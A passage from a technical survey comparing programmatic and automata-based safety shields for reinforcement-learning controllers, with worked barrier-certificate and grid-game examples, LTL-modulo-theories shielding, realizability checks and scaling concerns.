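The proof also assumes that the prediction is exact. A push of 14 at (2.5, 2) leads to a state just inside φ₂, where E₂ is about −0.4. If a disturbance adds 1 to the push, E₂ becomes 1.2, which puts the weight outside φ₂. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) therefore computes a set containing every next state the disturbance could cause, and allows the policy's action only if the whole set lies in φ. Its system, REVEL, finds invariants by abstract interpretation, which tracks an overestimate of the reachable states, but the soundness argument is the same.

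The resulting code is short. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) shows a shield of this kind for a quadcopter in about half a dozen lines, including a degree-4 polynomial in the angle and angular velocity. The paper's own tool, Aegis, replaces the polynomial with a linear test.

### What the proofs leave open

Zhu and colleagues prove that any program their algorithm returns is safe, but not that it will return one. The regions around the sampled states can shrink without limit, and there is no bound on how many uncovered states the algorithm may have to handle. They report that it worked well in practice. The algorithm for a finite safety game, by contrast, always stops with an answer.

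A failed search for a certificate also doesn't show that the program is dangerous, because the template may be too simple. Murali and colleagues give an example with states numbered on a line, where 1, 3 and 5 are initial and 2 and 4 are unsafe. The system never visits an unsafe state, but a certificate would have to change sign four times between 1 and 5, and a polynomial of degree 2 can change sign only twice. They note that polynomials of any fixed degree fail on a similar example. The usual remedy is a richer template, but *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that the search then typically takes more computation and may still be inconclusive. It proposes using several simple functions instead of one complicated one.

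Even without a template, whether a certificate exists depends on how robust the system's safety is. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) proves that every robustly safe differential equation has one, meaning every equation that stays safe under some small perturbation. That certificate need not be a polynomial of degree 4. If the system is safe but not robustly so, a certificate may not exist. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) gives a smooth, safe system for which no continuous function of the state alone meets the usual conditions.

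The Duffing oscillator itself shows how little a missing certificate can mean. Zhu and colleagues write that neither program is safe on its own from every initial state, but P₂ is, at least under the differential equations. With P₂ in control, ẏ = −2.94y − 0.12x − x³. The weight's energy is

V = y²/2 + 0.06x² + x⁴/4

and its rate of change is −2.94y², so it never rises. V is at most 12.14 in the initial box, while every state with |y| > 5 has a V above 12.5, and every state with |x| > 5 has a V above 157. So P₂ keeps the weight safe from the entire initial box, including the parts that φ₂ misses.

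The function V − 12.5 fits the template of degree 4 but doesn't quite meet the step condition, because the approximation with steps of 0.01 seconds lets V rise by up to about 0.02 per step when y is near zero. The algorithm therefore could not have returned exactly this function, but if P₂ had come first, the continuous system would have been safe without a second program.

No theorem limits how often a programmatic shield interferes. An automata-based shield blocks only actions that are dangerous in some environment that fits its abstraction, whereas a programmatic shield blocks every action that leads out of the invariant φ. This invariant contains only the states that a particular certificate proves safe for a particular program, and the set of states from which some controller could stay safe may be much larger.

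The rejected push of 20 would have taken the weight to about (2.52, 2.007), where V is 12.48. Because this is below 12.5, P₂ would have kept the weight safe from there under the differential equations.

Zhu and colleagues say only that they are "unsure" about states where the certificate is positive, because they have no proof that these states are safe or unsafe. Shi and colleagues overstate this when they say that a positive value means the system will inevitably become unsafe.

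## The two abstractions compared on one small system

Both kinds of shield can block safe actions, but for different reasons. The reasons are easiest to see on a system small enough to solve exactly. The made-up example below uses numbers simple enough to check by hand.

The state is a single number x. At each step the controller picks a push u between −1 and 1, and a disturbance d between −0.1 and 0.1 adds to it. The next state is

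x′ = 1.2x + u + d

Without a push, x grows by 20% per step, much as a rod tips faster the further it leans. The system starts with x between −2 and 2, and it is safe while −6 ≤ x < 6. Safety depends only on the current value of x, so the safety automaton needs no memory and the game's states are just the values of x.

### The largest set any controller can hold

When the state is far enough from zero, even the strongest push can't stop it from moving farther away. If x is positive and the controller pushes with −1, the worst disturbance is +0.1 and the next state is 1.2x − 0.9. This is no larger than x exactly when 0.2x ≤ 0.9, or x ≤ 4.5.

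If x exceeds 4.5 by e, the worst disturbance takes it to 4.5 + 1.2e at the next step, even at full push. The excess therefore grows by 20% per step. From 4.6, a steady disturbance of +0.1 takes the system past 6 in 15 steps, and a weaker push would speed this up.

From any state between 0 and 4.5, some push keeps the next state within |x| ≤ 4.5 despite any disturbance. At 4.5, a full push leads to a state between 4.3 and 4.5, and near zero the controller can cancel 1.2x completely. The same holds on the negative side. The largest set in which any controller can keep the state is therefore |x| ≤ 4.5. An ideal shield would allow every push that keeps x in this set whatever the disturbance, and block the rest.

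### The game on a grid

To get a finite game, we divide the line into cells of equal width w. Each cell includes its lower end but not its upper end, so with w = 1 the cells are [−6, −5), [−5, −4) and so on up to [5, 6). The controller may choose only the pushes −1, 0 and 1.

Brorholt and colleagues define the moves of such a game so that, under a given action, a cell leads to every cell that at least one of its points can reach. The controller moves first, as in the tank game, and the same rounds of deletion find the winning region. Brorholt and colleagues prove that any strategy that is safe in this game is also safe in the real system, so no grid can keep a state beyond 4.5 in this example.

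From the cell [a, b), a push u leads to the states in [1.2a + u − 0.1, 1.2b + u + 0.1). Any state outside [−6, 6) counts as unsafe. In *Uppaal Coshy*, such states go into a dummy cell, which the user can declare safe or unsafe.

The algorithm deletes cells in mirrored pairs, so the table lists only the positive ones:

| Cell width | Cells | Round 1 deletes | Round 2 deletes | Round 3 deletes | Winning region |
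|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | [0, 6) | – | – | Empty |
| 3 | 4 | [3, 6) | Nothing | – | [−3, 3) |
| 1 | 12 | [5, 6) | [4, 5) | Nothing | [−4, 4) |
| 0.5 | 24 | [5.5, 6) | [5, 5.5) | [4.5, 5) | [−4.5, 4.5) |

At width 6, even a full push from [0, 6) can lead to states just under 6.3, because the cell contains points just under 6. The first round deletes both cells, so no shield exists, although a controller could easily keep the real system safe from every initial state.

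At width 3, the cell [0, 3) remains because a push of −1 leads to states between −1.1 and 2.7. A push of 0 could lead to 3.7, which lies in a deleted cell, and a push of 1 could lead to 4.7. The resulting shield allows only −1 in [0, 3) and only 1 in [−3, 0), which leaves the policy no choice. The shield requires a full push of −1 even at x = 0, where the system needs no push.

With cells of width 1, the first round deletes [5, 6), from which a full push can lead to 6.3. The second round deletes [4, 5), from which a full push can lead to states just under 5.1, which lie in [5, 6). The cell [3, 4) survives because a full push from there leads to states between 2.5 and 3.9.

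At width 0.5, the third round deletes [4.5, 5) and leaves [4, 4.5). A full push from [4, 4.5) leads to states in [3.7, 4.5), so a fourth round deletes nothing. The winning region then matches the largest controllable set except for the point 4.5.

### Why the coarser grids lose safe states

The width-1 game deletes the state x = 4.2, but if the controller keeps pushing with −1, the real system returns from there to the winning region in at most three steps. In the worst case, the disturbance stays at +0.1 and the state goes from 4.2 to 4.14, 4.07 and then 3.98.

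The game records only that x is in [4, 5), so the state could also be 4.99. From 4.99 a full push can lead to 5.09, which is in [5, 6). That cell also contains 5.99, and from there a full push can lead to 6.29. So the game contains a two-step path from 4.2 to a violation, but only because the state jumps from 4.2 to 4.99 and later from 5.09 to 5.99. In effect, the environment controls the disturbance and can also move the state anywhere in its cell before each step.

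Cutting every cell in two never shrinks the winning region, because each half can reach only states that the whole cell could reach. But a grid with smaller cells doesn't always give a larger winning region. A grid of 8 cells of width 1.5 gives a region of [−4.5, 4.5), which is larger than the region from 12 cells of width 1. It is also larger than the region from 30 cells of width 0.4, which is [−4.4, 4.4). In this system, the region ends at the last cell boundary that is no further out than 4.5, so the placement of the boundaries matters as well as the number of cells.

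*Uppaal Coshy* lets the user set both a width and an offset for each variable. Here, shifting the width-1 grid by half a cell puts boundaries at 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. A full push from [3.5, 4.5) leads to states from 3.1 up to 4.5, so this cell stays in the region, which grows to [−4.5, 4.5) without any extra cells. This shift is obvious only because the answer is already known. For a real system, a designer would probably have to try several grids.

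The same effects appear in larger systems. Brorholt and colleagues computed a shield for a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in motion by hitting it. When they used a tool that overestimates which cells can be reached, they could not prove that any safe strategy exists until they reduced the cell width from 0.02 to 0.01, which quadrupled the number of cells. Their method, which simulates a few points from each cell, produced a shield even at width 0.02. When the method used at least four sample points per dimension, there were no violations in a million test episodes with random actions.

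Simulation can cause the opposite error, because it can miss moves that the real system can make. In a voltage-converter example, Brorholt and colleagues used cells of width 0.05. They obtained a shield with two sample points per dimension, but with three or four, the initial state was unsafe in the game because the extra points revealed moves that two points had missed. At width 0.02, they obtained a shield in every case they tried.

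*Uppaal Coshy* can miss a move between cells because it draws random effects from their distribution instead of always taking the worst case. In the width-0.5 game, the cell [4.5, 5) is unsafe because a full push from just under 5 can lead to a state slightly above 5. Of the points that the tool would simulate in this cell, only the highest can reach the next cell, and only if d is positive. If positive and negative disturbances are equally likely, a single simulation from that point misses the move half the time, and the game then keeps a cell from which the system can escape. The tool lets the user repeat each simulation, and ten repetitions would cut the chance of missing the move to about 1 in 1,000. Brorholt and colleagues also mention using the worst-case value of a random effect where it is known. Here that means simulating both d = 0.1 and d = −0.1, which finds the move every time.

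### One program and its invariant

For a programmatic shield, take the backup program u = −0.25x. Substituting it into the system gives

x′ = 0.95x + d

The program stays within the push limit only when |x| ≤ 4, since at x = 4 its push is already −1. Let E(x) = x² − 16. The candidate invariant φ is the set of states where E(x) ≤ 0, which means |x| ≤ 4. From any state in φ, the next state is at most 0.95 · 4 + 0.1 = 3.9 away from zero, so φ is an inductive invariant. It contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones.

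This proof covers every real number in φ at once, without dividing φ into cells. But φ leaves out the states between 4 and 4.5, from which a controller could stay safe. At 4.2, the program would need a push of −1.05, which the system can't deliver. A more complicated certificate wouldn't add these states, because the limit comes from the program itself.

A different multiplier does help. The program u = −gx stays within the push limit as long as |x| ≤ 1/g, so a smaller g allows a wider region. But the push must still outweigh the growth and the disturbance. An interval |x| ≤ c is invariant only if

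(1.2 − g)c + 0.1 ≤ c

For multipliers between 0.2 and 1.2, this means c must be at least 0.1/(g − 0.2). Both requirements can be met only if g is at least 2/9. At g = 2/9, only c = 4.5 meets both, and the program u = −(2/9)x then holds the largest set that any controller could hold.

It has no margin, though. Rounding 2/9 to 0.22 makes the proof fail, as it should, because a steady disturbance of +0.1 then pushes the state past 4.5 no matter where it starts. With a multiplier of 0.25, every interval from |x| ≤ 2 to |x| ≤ 4 is invariant, and small errors in the multiplier do little harm.

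The method of Zhu and colleagues stops once the invariants cover the initial states, so it doesn't look for the widest region. If the policy pushes hard, a program that imitates it might be u = −0.5x, which stays within the push limit only up to |x| = 2. That range covers the initial states, so the search would stop after covering less than half of the controllable set.

Xiong and Jagannathan, who also worked on the 2019 paper, replaced imitation for this step in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They found that when a policy pursues complex goals, a linear program that imitates it often can't be verified. They computed linear controllers with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method that minimizes a weighted sum of squared states and squared pushes. This method doesn't aim for the widest region either. For the small system, it always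 gives a multiplier above 0.366, however heavily the weights penalize pushing, so the push limit confines the program to |x| ≤ 2.73. They varied both the weights and the dynamics to get a family of controllers, then searched for a safe order in which to use them.

Combining programs can cover states that one program alone does not, but this depends on how the proof combines them. Suppose a controller applies u = −1 when x is between 4 and 4.5, u = +1 when x is between −4.5 and −4, and u = −0.25x in between. It keeps every state in |x| ≤ 4.5 within that range. But the program that always applies u = −1 has no safe invariant, because it eventually drives the state below −6. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm requires a separate invariant for each program before joining them, so it could not use this program. It could cover the outer states by adding u = −(2/9)x as a second program, if the initial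 states extended that far.

### A certificate that fails under disturbance

Zhu and colleagues allow disturbances in their model, and their step condition, as printed, requires that E never increase on any transition. No useful polynomial satisfies this condition in the small system, even though the plain induction above proves φ invariant.

To see why, let y be any number between −0.1 and 0.1. With u = −0.25x, the system can move in one step from 0 to y, when d = y, and from y to 0, when d = −0.95y. If E never increases, the first move gives E(y) ≤ E(0) and the second gives E(0) ≤ E(y). So E is constant between −0.1 and 0.1. Since E is a polynomial, it must then be constant everywhere, so it can't be positive in the unsafe states and at most zero in the initial ones.

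Raising the polynomial's degree therefore doesn't help. The disturbance causes the problem, since without it x′ = 0.95x and x² − 16 never increases. Even with the disturbance, a non-polynomial function such as max(|x|, 2) − 4 can satisfy the condition, because it is flat around zero, where the disturbance can push the state outwards.

Polynomials work again if we replace the condition E(x′) ≤ E(x) with E(x′) ≤ 0.95E(x). If E(x) is at most zero, then so is E(x′), so the induction still holds. Where E is negative, the new condition lets it rise a little. At x = 0, E is −16 and may rise to −15.2, so a disturbance that raises it to −15.99 is allowed.

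The polynomial x² − 16 satisfies this version, and the following identity proves it:

16 − (0.95x + d)² = 0.95(16 − x²) + 20(0.01 − d²) + 0.0475(x − 20d)² + 0.6

The left side is −E(x′) and the first term on the right is −0.95E(x). When |d| ≤ 0.1, the other terms are never negative, so E(x′) is below 0.95E(x). This is a sum-of-squares proof, and the search for one remains convex because the factor 0.95 is fixed in advance. But the designer has to choose a suitable factor, and a factor of 1, which gives back the original condition, fails.

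Disturbances are also a problem for neural network certificates. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, write that existing methods give guarantees only for fixed dynamics without perturbations. They derive conditions for bounded perturbations from Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. The same idea works here. Without a disturbance, the program takes any state in φ to within 3.8 of zero, where E is at most −1.56. The slope of E is at most 8 in φ, so a disturbance of 0.1 can raise E by at most 0.8, and E stays negative.

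### The same decision under both shields

Suppose the system is at x = 3.1 and the policy proposes no push. The next state will be between 3.62 and 3.82. Both ends lie in φ, so the shield with the program u = −0.25x allows the policy's action.

The width-1 grid shield forbids doing nothing. The state is in the cell [3, 4), and from some points in that cell, such as 3.9, doing nothing leads beyond 4. The shield must allow the same actions throughout a cell, so it allows only a push of −1. In this example the two shields protect the same set of states, apart from the endpoint 4, so they differ only because the grid shield rounds the state to a cell.

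At x = 3.4, the programmatic shield can be the stricter of the two. Doing nothing leads to a state between 3.98 and 4.18, and the programmatic shield blocks this action because part of that range is outside φ. A shield with a grid of width 0.5 allows it, because every point of [3, 3.5) leads to a state below 4.3 and the winning region extends to 4.5. Here the grid's rounding restricts the controller less than the choice of backup program does.

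The table gives the distance from zero up to which each shield lets the policy do nothing:

| Shield | Protected states | Allows u = 0 up to |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | −4.5 to 4.5 | 3.67 |
| Grid, width 3 | −3 to 3 | Never |
| Grid, width 1 | −4 to 4 | 3 |
| Grid, width 1, shifted by half a cell | −4.5 to 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Grid, width 0.5 | −4.5 to 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Program u = −0.25x | −4 to 4 | 3.25 |
| Program u = −(2/9)x | −4.5 to 4.5 | 3.67 |

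The program with multiplier 2/9 gives an ideal shield, because its invariant is the largest controllable set and the shield tests the exact state. The width-0.5 grid protects essentially the same states but unnecessarily blocks u = 0 between 3.5 and 3.67. Smaller cells would narrow this gap. The extra computation is trivial with one variable but grows quickly with more.

The programmatic shield can also check any push. At x = 3.1, with the program u = −0.25x, it allows everything from −1 to 0.18. The grid game can't check a push of 0.1, which isn't one of its three actions, so the policy must choose from those three or the designer must add more. In this system, having only three actions doesn't shrink the set of safe states, because near the edge the full push is the best one anyway.

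The game covers every controller that can be built from the listed actions but tracks the state only to within a grid cell, while the invariant describes exact states for a single controller. A designer can improve the grid mechanically by splitting cells, as long as the computation remains feasible. There is no similarly mechanical way to improve the program. A better multiplier, a second program or a different certificate condition might each help, but the solver's failure doesn't show which one is needed.

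Working with exact states also requires an exact model. Xiong and Jagannathan's method handles only linear systems, and they suggest treating a nonlinear system as a linear one with the approximation error counted as extra noise. Like REVEL, their shield accounts for every next state the noise could produce, so a larger error makes it more cautious, much as a wider cell does in the game. In the small system, if d could reach 0.2 instead of 0.1, the largest controllable set would shrink from |x| ≤ 4.5 to |x| ≤ 4, and the ideal shield would allow u = 0 only up to 3.17.

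The effect of the lost states depends on where the policy takes the system. The choice between the two programs in the table would make no difference to a policy that keeps x between −2 and 2 with gentle pushes, but the width-3 grid would override that policy at almost every step. In Zhu and colleagues' basic pendulum example, the invariant is much smaller than the set of permitted states, yet the backup program never overrode the network in their simulations.

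## Which safety rules each kind of shield can state and enforce

The simplest safety rules are invariance properties, which require the system never to enter a given set of bad states. Other safety rules, such as the three-second rule for the hot-water tank's valve, also depend on what happened earlier.

The original automata-based shields of Alshiekh and colleagues can enforce any LTL safety formula, including rules that depend on earlier events. The designer must build the formula from true-or-false labels, and both the labels and the actions must be finite in number. The original programmatic shields of Zhu and colleagues can enforce only invariance properties, which rule out a fixed set of bad states and can't depend on earlier events. The designer can describe those states with inequalities over real numbers, and the policy can choose any real-valued action.

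### Turning memory into an invariant

The missing memory is easy to add, because the state of a safety automaton already records everything about the past that its rule depends on. Let s be the physical state and q the automaton's state, and treat the pair (s, q) as the state of one larger system. When the controller takes action a, the physical state changes to s′ and the automaton moves to q′ = δ(q, s, a), where δ is its transition function. A run obeys the rule exactly when the automaton never enters its error state, so the bad states of the larger system are

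{(s, q) : q = error}

This set is fixed, and staying out of it is an invariance property. The product game pairs states in the same way, but the argument doesn't require the number of physical states to be finite, so it also applies to real-valued states.

For the valve rule, each non-error state of the automaton consists of a mode, "open" or "closed", and a counter c of how many steps the valve has been in that mode, up to 3. Switching modes resets c to 1.

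A simple backup program keeps the setting while c is below 3. Once c is 3, it opens the valve if the water level x is below 50 litres and closes it otherwise. If the level has to stay between 1 and 99 litres, this program has the invariant

open: 1 ≤ x ≤ 93 + 2c
closed: 4 − c ≤ x ≤ 99

Opening the valve can add 2 litres during the move to c = 1, where the limit is 95 litres. The shield therefore allows the valve to open only at 93 litres or less, as the automata-based shield does.

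The two modes have different limits, so each needs its own polynomial certificate:

E_open = (x − 1)(x − 93 − 2c)
E_closed = (x − 4 + c)(x − 99)

The counter also becomes an extra variable. A degree-4 polynomial has 15 coefficients in two variables and 35 in three. Adding this valve rule to a two-variable system, such as the Duffing oscillator, would raise the number of unknowns from 15 to 70, because it requires two polynomials with 35 coefficients each. The solver would also have to check each step that switches modes, which involves both polynomials.

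Treating the counter as a number helps more when the time steps are short. A controller that acts every 0.01 seconds has to count to 300 to hold a valve for three seconds. Using a separate polynomial for every counter value would require 600 polynomials with 9,000 unknowns, while two polynomials that include the counter as a variable would still have only 70 unknowns in total. An automata-based shield needs separate states for each counter value, so its safety automaton has 600 states, and the game combines each of them with every grid cell.

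The shortcut works here because the limits change steadily as the counter rises. If an automaton's states record unrelated events, such as which of several alarms has sounded, each state may need its own polynomial. The number of states can also grow very quickly with the length of the formula. The 2019 tool would also need an extension, because it describes systems by differential equations, which can't express a counter that jumps back to 1.

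### Inequalities in a finite game

A safety rule might require a car's speed v, in metres per second, to stay below twice its distance d from an obstacle, in metres. In a programmatic shield, this rule is the single inequality v < 2d.

The rule is also easy to state for an automata-based shield. The designer defines a label that is true when v < 2d and requires it always to be true. But the game can account for future changes in the label only if it includes a finite model of speed and distance.

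Suppose the designer uses cells 1 metre long and 1 metre per second high. A cell counts as safe only if every point in it obeys the rule, so between 10 and 11 metres from the obstacle the game must keep the speed below 20 metres per second, even though the rule allows almost 21.8 at 10.9 metres. Covering distances up to 50 metres and speeds up to 40 metres per second takes 2,000 such cells. Reducing the lost speed to a tenth of its size takes 200,000 smaller cells.

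A designer who knows the rule in advance could use 2d − v as one of the grid's variables, which would put the boundary on a cell edge. But this helps with only one inequality, and the boundary of a second rule would again cut through cells if it had a different slope or were curved.

Rules that connect an action to a measurement cause similar trouble. "Move less than the distance the sensor shows" has infinitely many cases, and a finite game can represent it only after the designer divides both distances and movements into steps.

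### Arithmetic inside temporal rules

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to do this by hand. It uses LTL modulo theories, an extension of LTL that replaces labels with comparisons between numbers, such as y ≤ x. The "theory" is the kind of arithmetic used, such as integer or real arithmetic.

In their running example, the environment picks a reading x and the policy answers with an output y, both integers. The rule is

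G((x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x))

A reading below 10 requires an output above 9 at the next step, and a reading of 10 or more requires an output no larger than the reading. Always outputting 10 satisfies both requirements.

Each player has infinitely many moves, but the rule depends only on whether three comparisons are true: x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. The method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable. On its own, this would give the controller too much freedom. At x = 5, for example, it could make both y > 9 and y ≤ x true, which no number does. A solver therefore works out which combinations are possible for which readings:

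| Reading x | Possible combinations |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | y > 9 and y ≤ x; y > 9 and y > x; y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x |
| Exactly 9 | y > 9 and y > x; y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x |
| 8 or less | y > 9 and y > x; y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x; y ≤ 9 and y > x |

This gives an ordinary finite game, in which the environment picks one of three classes of readings and the controller picks a combination that the class permits. Rodríguez and Sánchez introduced this reduction in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories* (2023). The controller can win the finite game exactly when it can satisfy the original rule. The reduction derives the classes from the rule itself, so it can't fail to find a shield that exists, as the coarsest grid did in the one-variable example. It requires a theory for which a solver can always decide formulas of the form "there is an x such that for all y …", such as linear arithmetic over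 the integers or polynomial arithmetic over the reals.

At run time, the shield finds the class of the current reading and the combination that the policy's output produces. If the winning region permits that combination, the shield passes the output through unchanged. Otherwise, it picks a permitted combination and uses a solver to find a number that produces it. This run-time use of a solver comes from *Adaptive Reactive Synthesis for LTL and LTLf Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2024).

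Suppose the readings are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the policy outputs 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four outputs satisfy the rule. At the fifth step, the previous reading of 5 requires an output above 9, and the current reading of 10 requires an output of at most 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only integer that meets both conditions.

Often many numbers are safe, and the solver can search for the one closest to the policy's choice. This improves on the original post-shield, which could substitute any safe action, however different. A closest safe value always exists over the integers, but may not exist over the reals. For example, if the rule requires y > 9 and the policy proposes 8, every permitted value has another permitted value closer to 8, so the solver has to use a small tolerance.

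The shield can also be stricter than the rule. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a version that needs less computation because it follows a single winning strategy instead of the whole winning region. If that strategy picks "y > 9 and y ≤ x" at a reading of 15, the shield replaces an output of 6 even though it is safe. A second optimization drops classes that give the controller strictly more options than another class. In the example, the method would then treat every reading below 10 as if it were 9. At x = 0 it would reject y = 5, because at x = 9 no output is both greater than the reading and at most 9. Both optimizations keep the guarantee but make the shield less permissive.

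Rodríguez and colleagues tested the method on 13 rules from Wu and colleagues' shield, the only earlier one they knew of that handled such data. The new method took 0.157 milliseconds on average to compute an output, compared with 0.557 for the earlier one. Asking for the closest safe output raised the new method's average to about 0.171 milliseconds. The earlier method handles only linear arithmetic over the reals, so it couldn't have enforced the integer version of the same rules.

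Another test used navigation in a grid world, with random noise in the agent's position that made the positions continuous. Each of ten trained agents collided in 1% to 6% of its 100 episodes without a shield and in none with one. Success rates stayed the same or rose with the shield, but checking every action increased running time by 182% to 251%. The rule only required the agent not to collide at the next step, so the test exercised the shield's arithmetic more than its memory of earlier steps.

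*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026), a more recent application, uses both to shield a simulated four-legged robot whose commands come from a language model. A command has 17 bits and a sensor reading has 20, which gives about 137 billion combinations, so writing LTL rules bit by bit would be impractical. The designer can instead write "on slippery ground, speed is at most 3". In 480 runs of 1,000 steps for each setting, the unshielded robot broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the instructions, 560 times when a language model planned the movements, and 356 times when the planner also received explanations of its errors. The shielded robot broke no rules in any setting, and the shield used about 0.1 milliseconds of each 20-millisecond control cycle.

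### When rules contradict each other

Richer rule languages also let designers write rules that no controller can obey. Logicians call a rule realizable if some controller can obey it whatever the environment does.

Changing y ≤ x to y < x in the running example makes the rule unrealizable over the integers. The environment can pick 5 and then 10, after which y must be above 9 and below 10. No integer satisfies this, but the real number 9.5 does, so the same formula can be realizable in one theory and not in another.

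*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding such sequences automatically. The method copies the rule for k steps and uses a solver to check whether some sequence of readings leads to a violation however the controller responds. It starts at k = 1 and increases k until it finds such a sequence. For a rule of the same form as this example, it finds none at k = 1 and finds a pair of readings at k = 2.

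Sometimes no fixed sequence of readings can show that a rule is unrealizable, because the environment has to react to the controller. In one example, the environment starts with a reading of 7. If the controller answers with a negative number, its next output must be above 9. Otherwise, its next output must be at most 9. The environment can make either requirement impossible to meet with its second reading. After a negative answer it picks 10, which requires an output below 10, and after any other answer it picks 18, which requires an output above 18. For every unrealizable safety rule, a search that allows such reactions succeeds at some k. But failing to find a fixed sequence doesn't show that a rule is realizable, however large k is.

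### Checking that a safe action always exists

Kim and colleagues make realizability the defining condition of what they call a proper shield. Let o be an observation, h the shield's record of the past and a an action. Before deployment, they check that

for all o and h, there is an a such that φ(a, o, h) is true

where φ stands for all the safety rules together. If the check fails, the designer has to change the rules. If it succeeds, the shield can always offer a replacement action.

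They applied this to a robot that crosses an unknown room using 23 distance readings from a laser scanner. At each step the robot turns and then moves forwards or backwards, each by a real-valued amount. A reading l at angle θ to the robot's side means an obstacle is l·|cos θ| to one side and l·|sin θ| ahead. If the sideways distance is at most half the robot's width, the obstacle is in the way, and the rule limits the forward movement to the distance ahead minus the scanner's offset. The angle θ depends on how far the robot has just turned, so the rule relates both parts of the action to the reading, and a finite game could only approximate it.

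A robot that stands still breaks none of these collision rules unless it is already touching something. It could therefore obey them without ever getting anywhere, so Kim and colleagues added a rule against loops. The shield keeps a list of the robot's most recent positions, headings and actions, sorted into grid cells, and forbids an action if the list already contains the same kind of action at the same place. After standing still once, the robot can't do so again in that place until the entry drops off the list, and in a tight corner it may run out of permitted actions.

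They first ran 500 episodes for each of several versions of the loop rule without checking realizability. The table shows in how many episodes the shield had no safe action to offer:

| Steps on the list | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

A longer list forbids more actions, and a coarser grid treats more actions as repeats. With 100 steps and 30 cells, the shield never failed in 500 test episodes, but the realizability check found situations in which it has no safe action. The test could easily have missed these situations, because 500 episodes without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

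They tested five agents with a version that passed the check. Four had collided in 1% to 4% of runs, and the collision rules alone eliminated those collisions. Adding the loop rule raised these agents' success rates by two or three percentage points. The fifth agent couldn't see the laser readings and had collided in 78% of runs. Its success rate rose from 22% to 40% with the collision rules, to 47% with the loop rule as well, and to 69% when the shield also chose the safe turn closest to the one the agent proposed.

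This blind agent still collided in about 1% of runs once the loop rule was active. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that fell between the laser beams, and expect more beams to prevent them. The shield enforced its rules, but the rules referred to the laser readings, not the obstacles. In a second environment, four agents had full information about each other's positions. They collided in 35% to 49% of runs without the shield and in none with it.

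The check may also reject usable shields, because it requires a safe action for every combination of observation and memory, including combinations that a shielded robot could never reach. It guarantees that a safe action exists, but finding one quickly is still an open problem. The shield gives its optimizer a time limit and falls back on any safe action if time runs out.

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues build shields for safety rules whose parameters become known only during the run. Their shields took a few minutes to compute in advance, then between a fraction of a second and a few seconds to adapt at each step. Recomputing the shield from scratch at each step was up to five times slower.

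### Numbers that carry over from one step to the next

LTL modulo theories can compare numbers within a step and carry a finite amount of information to the next step, such as whether the last reading was below 10. But if a rule can compare a number with an earlier number, as in "y is always greater than the previous x", the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every such rule.

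This is a serious restriction because equations of motion have this form. An agent's new position is its old position plus its last movement. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the positions into finitely many regions. They replace "x equals the previous x plus the previous a" with the rule "if x + a lies in r, then x lies in r at the next step" for each region r. They prove that this rewriting works if the current values fully determine the next ones and the rule compares each predicted variable only with constants. They suspect, but do not prove, that it also works for rules that compare two predicted variables.

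A shield needs to look only one step ahead for a robot that moves exactly as far as the shield permits and then stops. It needs to look further ahead for a car. A rule that keeps speed in metres per second below twice the distance in metres would allow a car to travel at 19 metres per second when it is 10 metres from a cliff, but by then it is too late to brake. A realizability check could show that no action helps in this state, but it wouldn't supply a better rule.

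The designer of an automata-based shield could define a single region containing all positions and speeds from which full braking stops the car before the cliff. Checking realizability would then mean checking that every state in the region has some action that leads back into it. A programmatic shield's certificate proves nearly the same thing, but for one particular program. The programmatic method also searches for the region, whereas the designer of the automata-based shield has to know it already.

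### Why "eventually" is out of reach

Neither original kind of shield can enforce "the drone eventually reaches its goal", because no finite run breaks this rule. The safety automaton would have no error state, so every game state would be winning and the shield would never block anything. An invariant can't enforce the rule either, because a drone can stay inside a safe region forever without reaching its goal.

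A shield that blocks only actions after which a violation is unavoidable must let the drone hover for one more step, and the same is true at every later step. To prevent endless hovering, a shield has to stop the policy at some point that the rule doesn't specify.

The designer can specify that point by adding a deadline. "The drone reaches its goal within 60 steps" is a safety rule because a violation shows at step 60, and a step counter turns it into an invariance property like the valve rule. But the shield needs a model accurate enough to guarantee arrival, and it may have to fly the drone itself as the deadline approaches. The loop rule of Kim and colleagues is a weaker substitute that prevents some ways of getting stuck but does not guarantee arrival. Their best agent still failed in 8% of runs.

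A shield that follows one complete strategy can in principle also enforce rules that require reaching a goal, because general LTL synthesis can compute strategies that reach the goal and set their own deadlines for doing so. Such a shield also causes the extra interference described above. *SafeTap* uses a general synthesis tool, and one of its example rules is that the robot must eventually return to a walk after a disturbance. Rodríguez and Sánchez's runs had no violations, but this doesn't show that the shield enforces the rule, because a run of 1,000 steps can't break a rule that has no deadline.

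## Synthesis experiments on time, memory and number of variables

A designer may be unable to build a shield for a sensible safety rule because the computation takes too long or runs out of memory. The number of state variables affects programmatic and automata-based shields differently.

### How the two problems grow

In the one-variable example above, a grid of 24 cells recovered nearly the whole controllable set. With 24 cells per axis, n variables require 24ⁿ cells, which is 576 for two variables and about 191 million for six.

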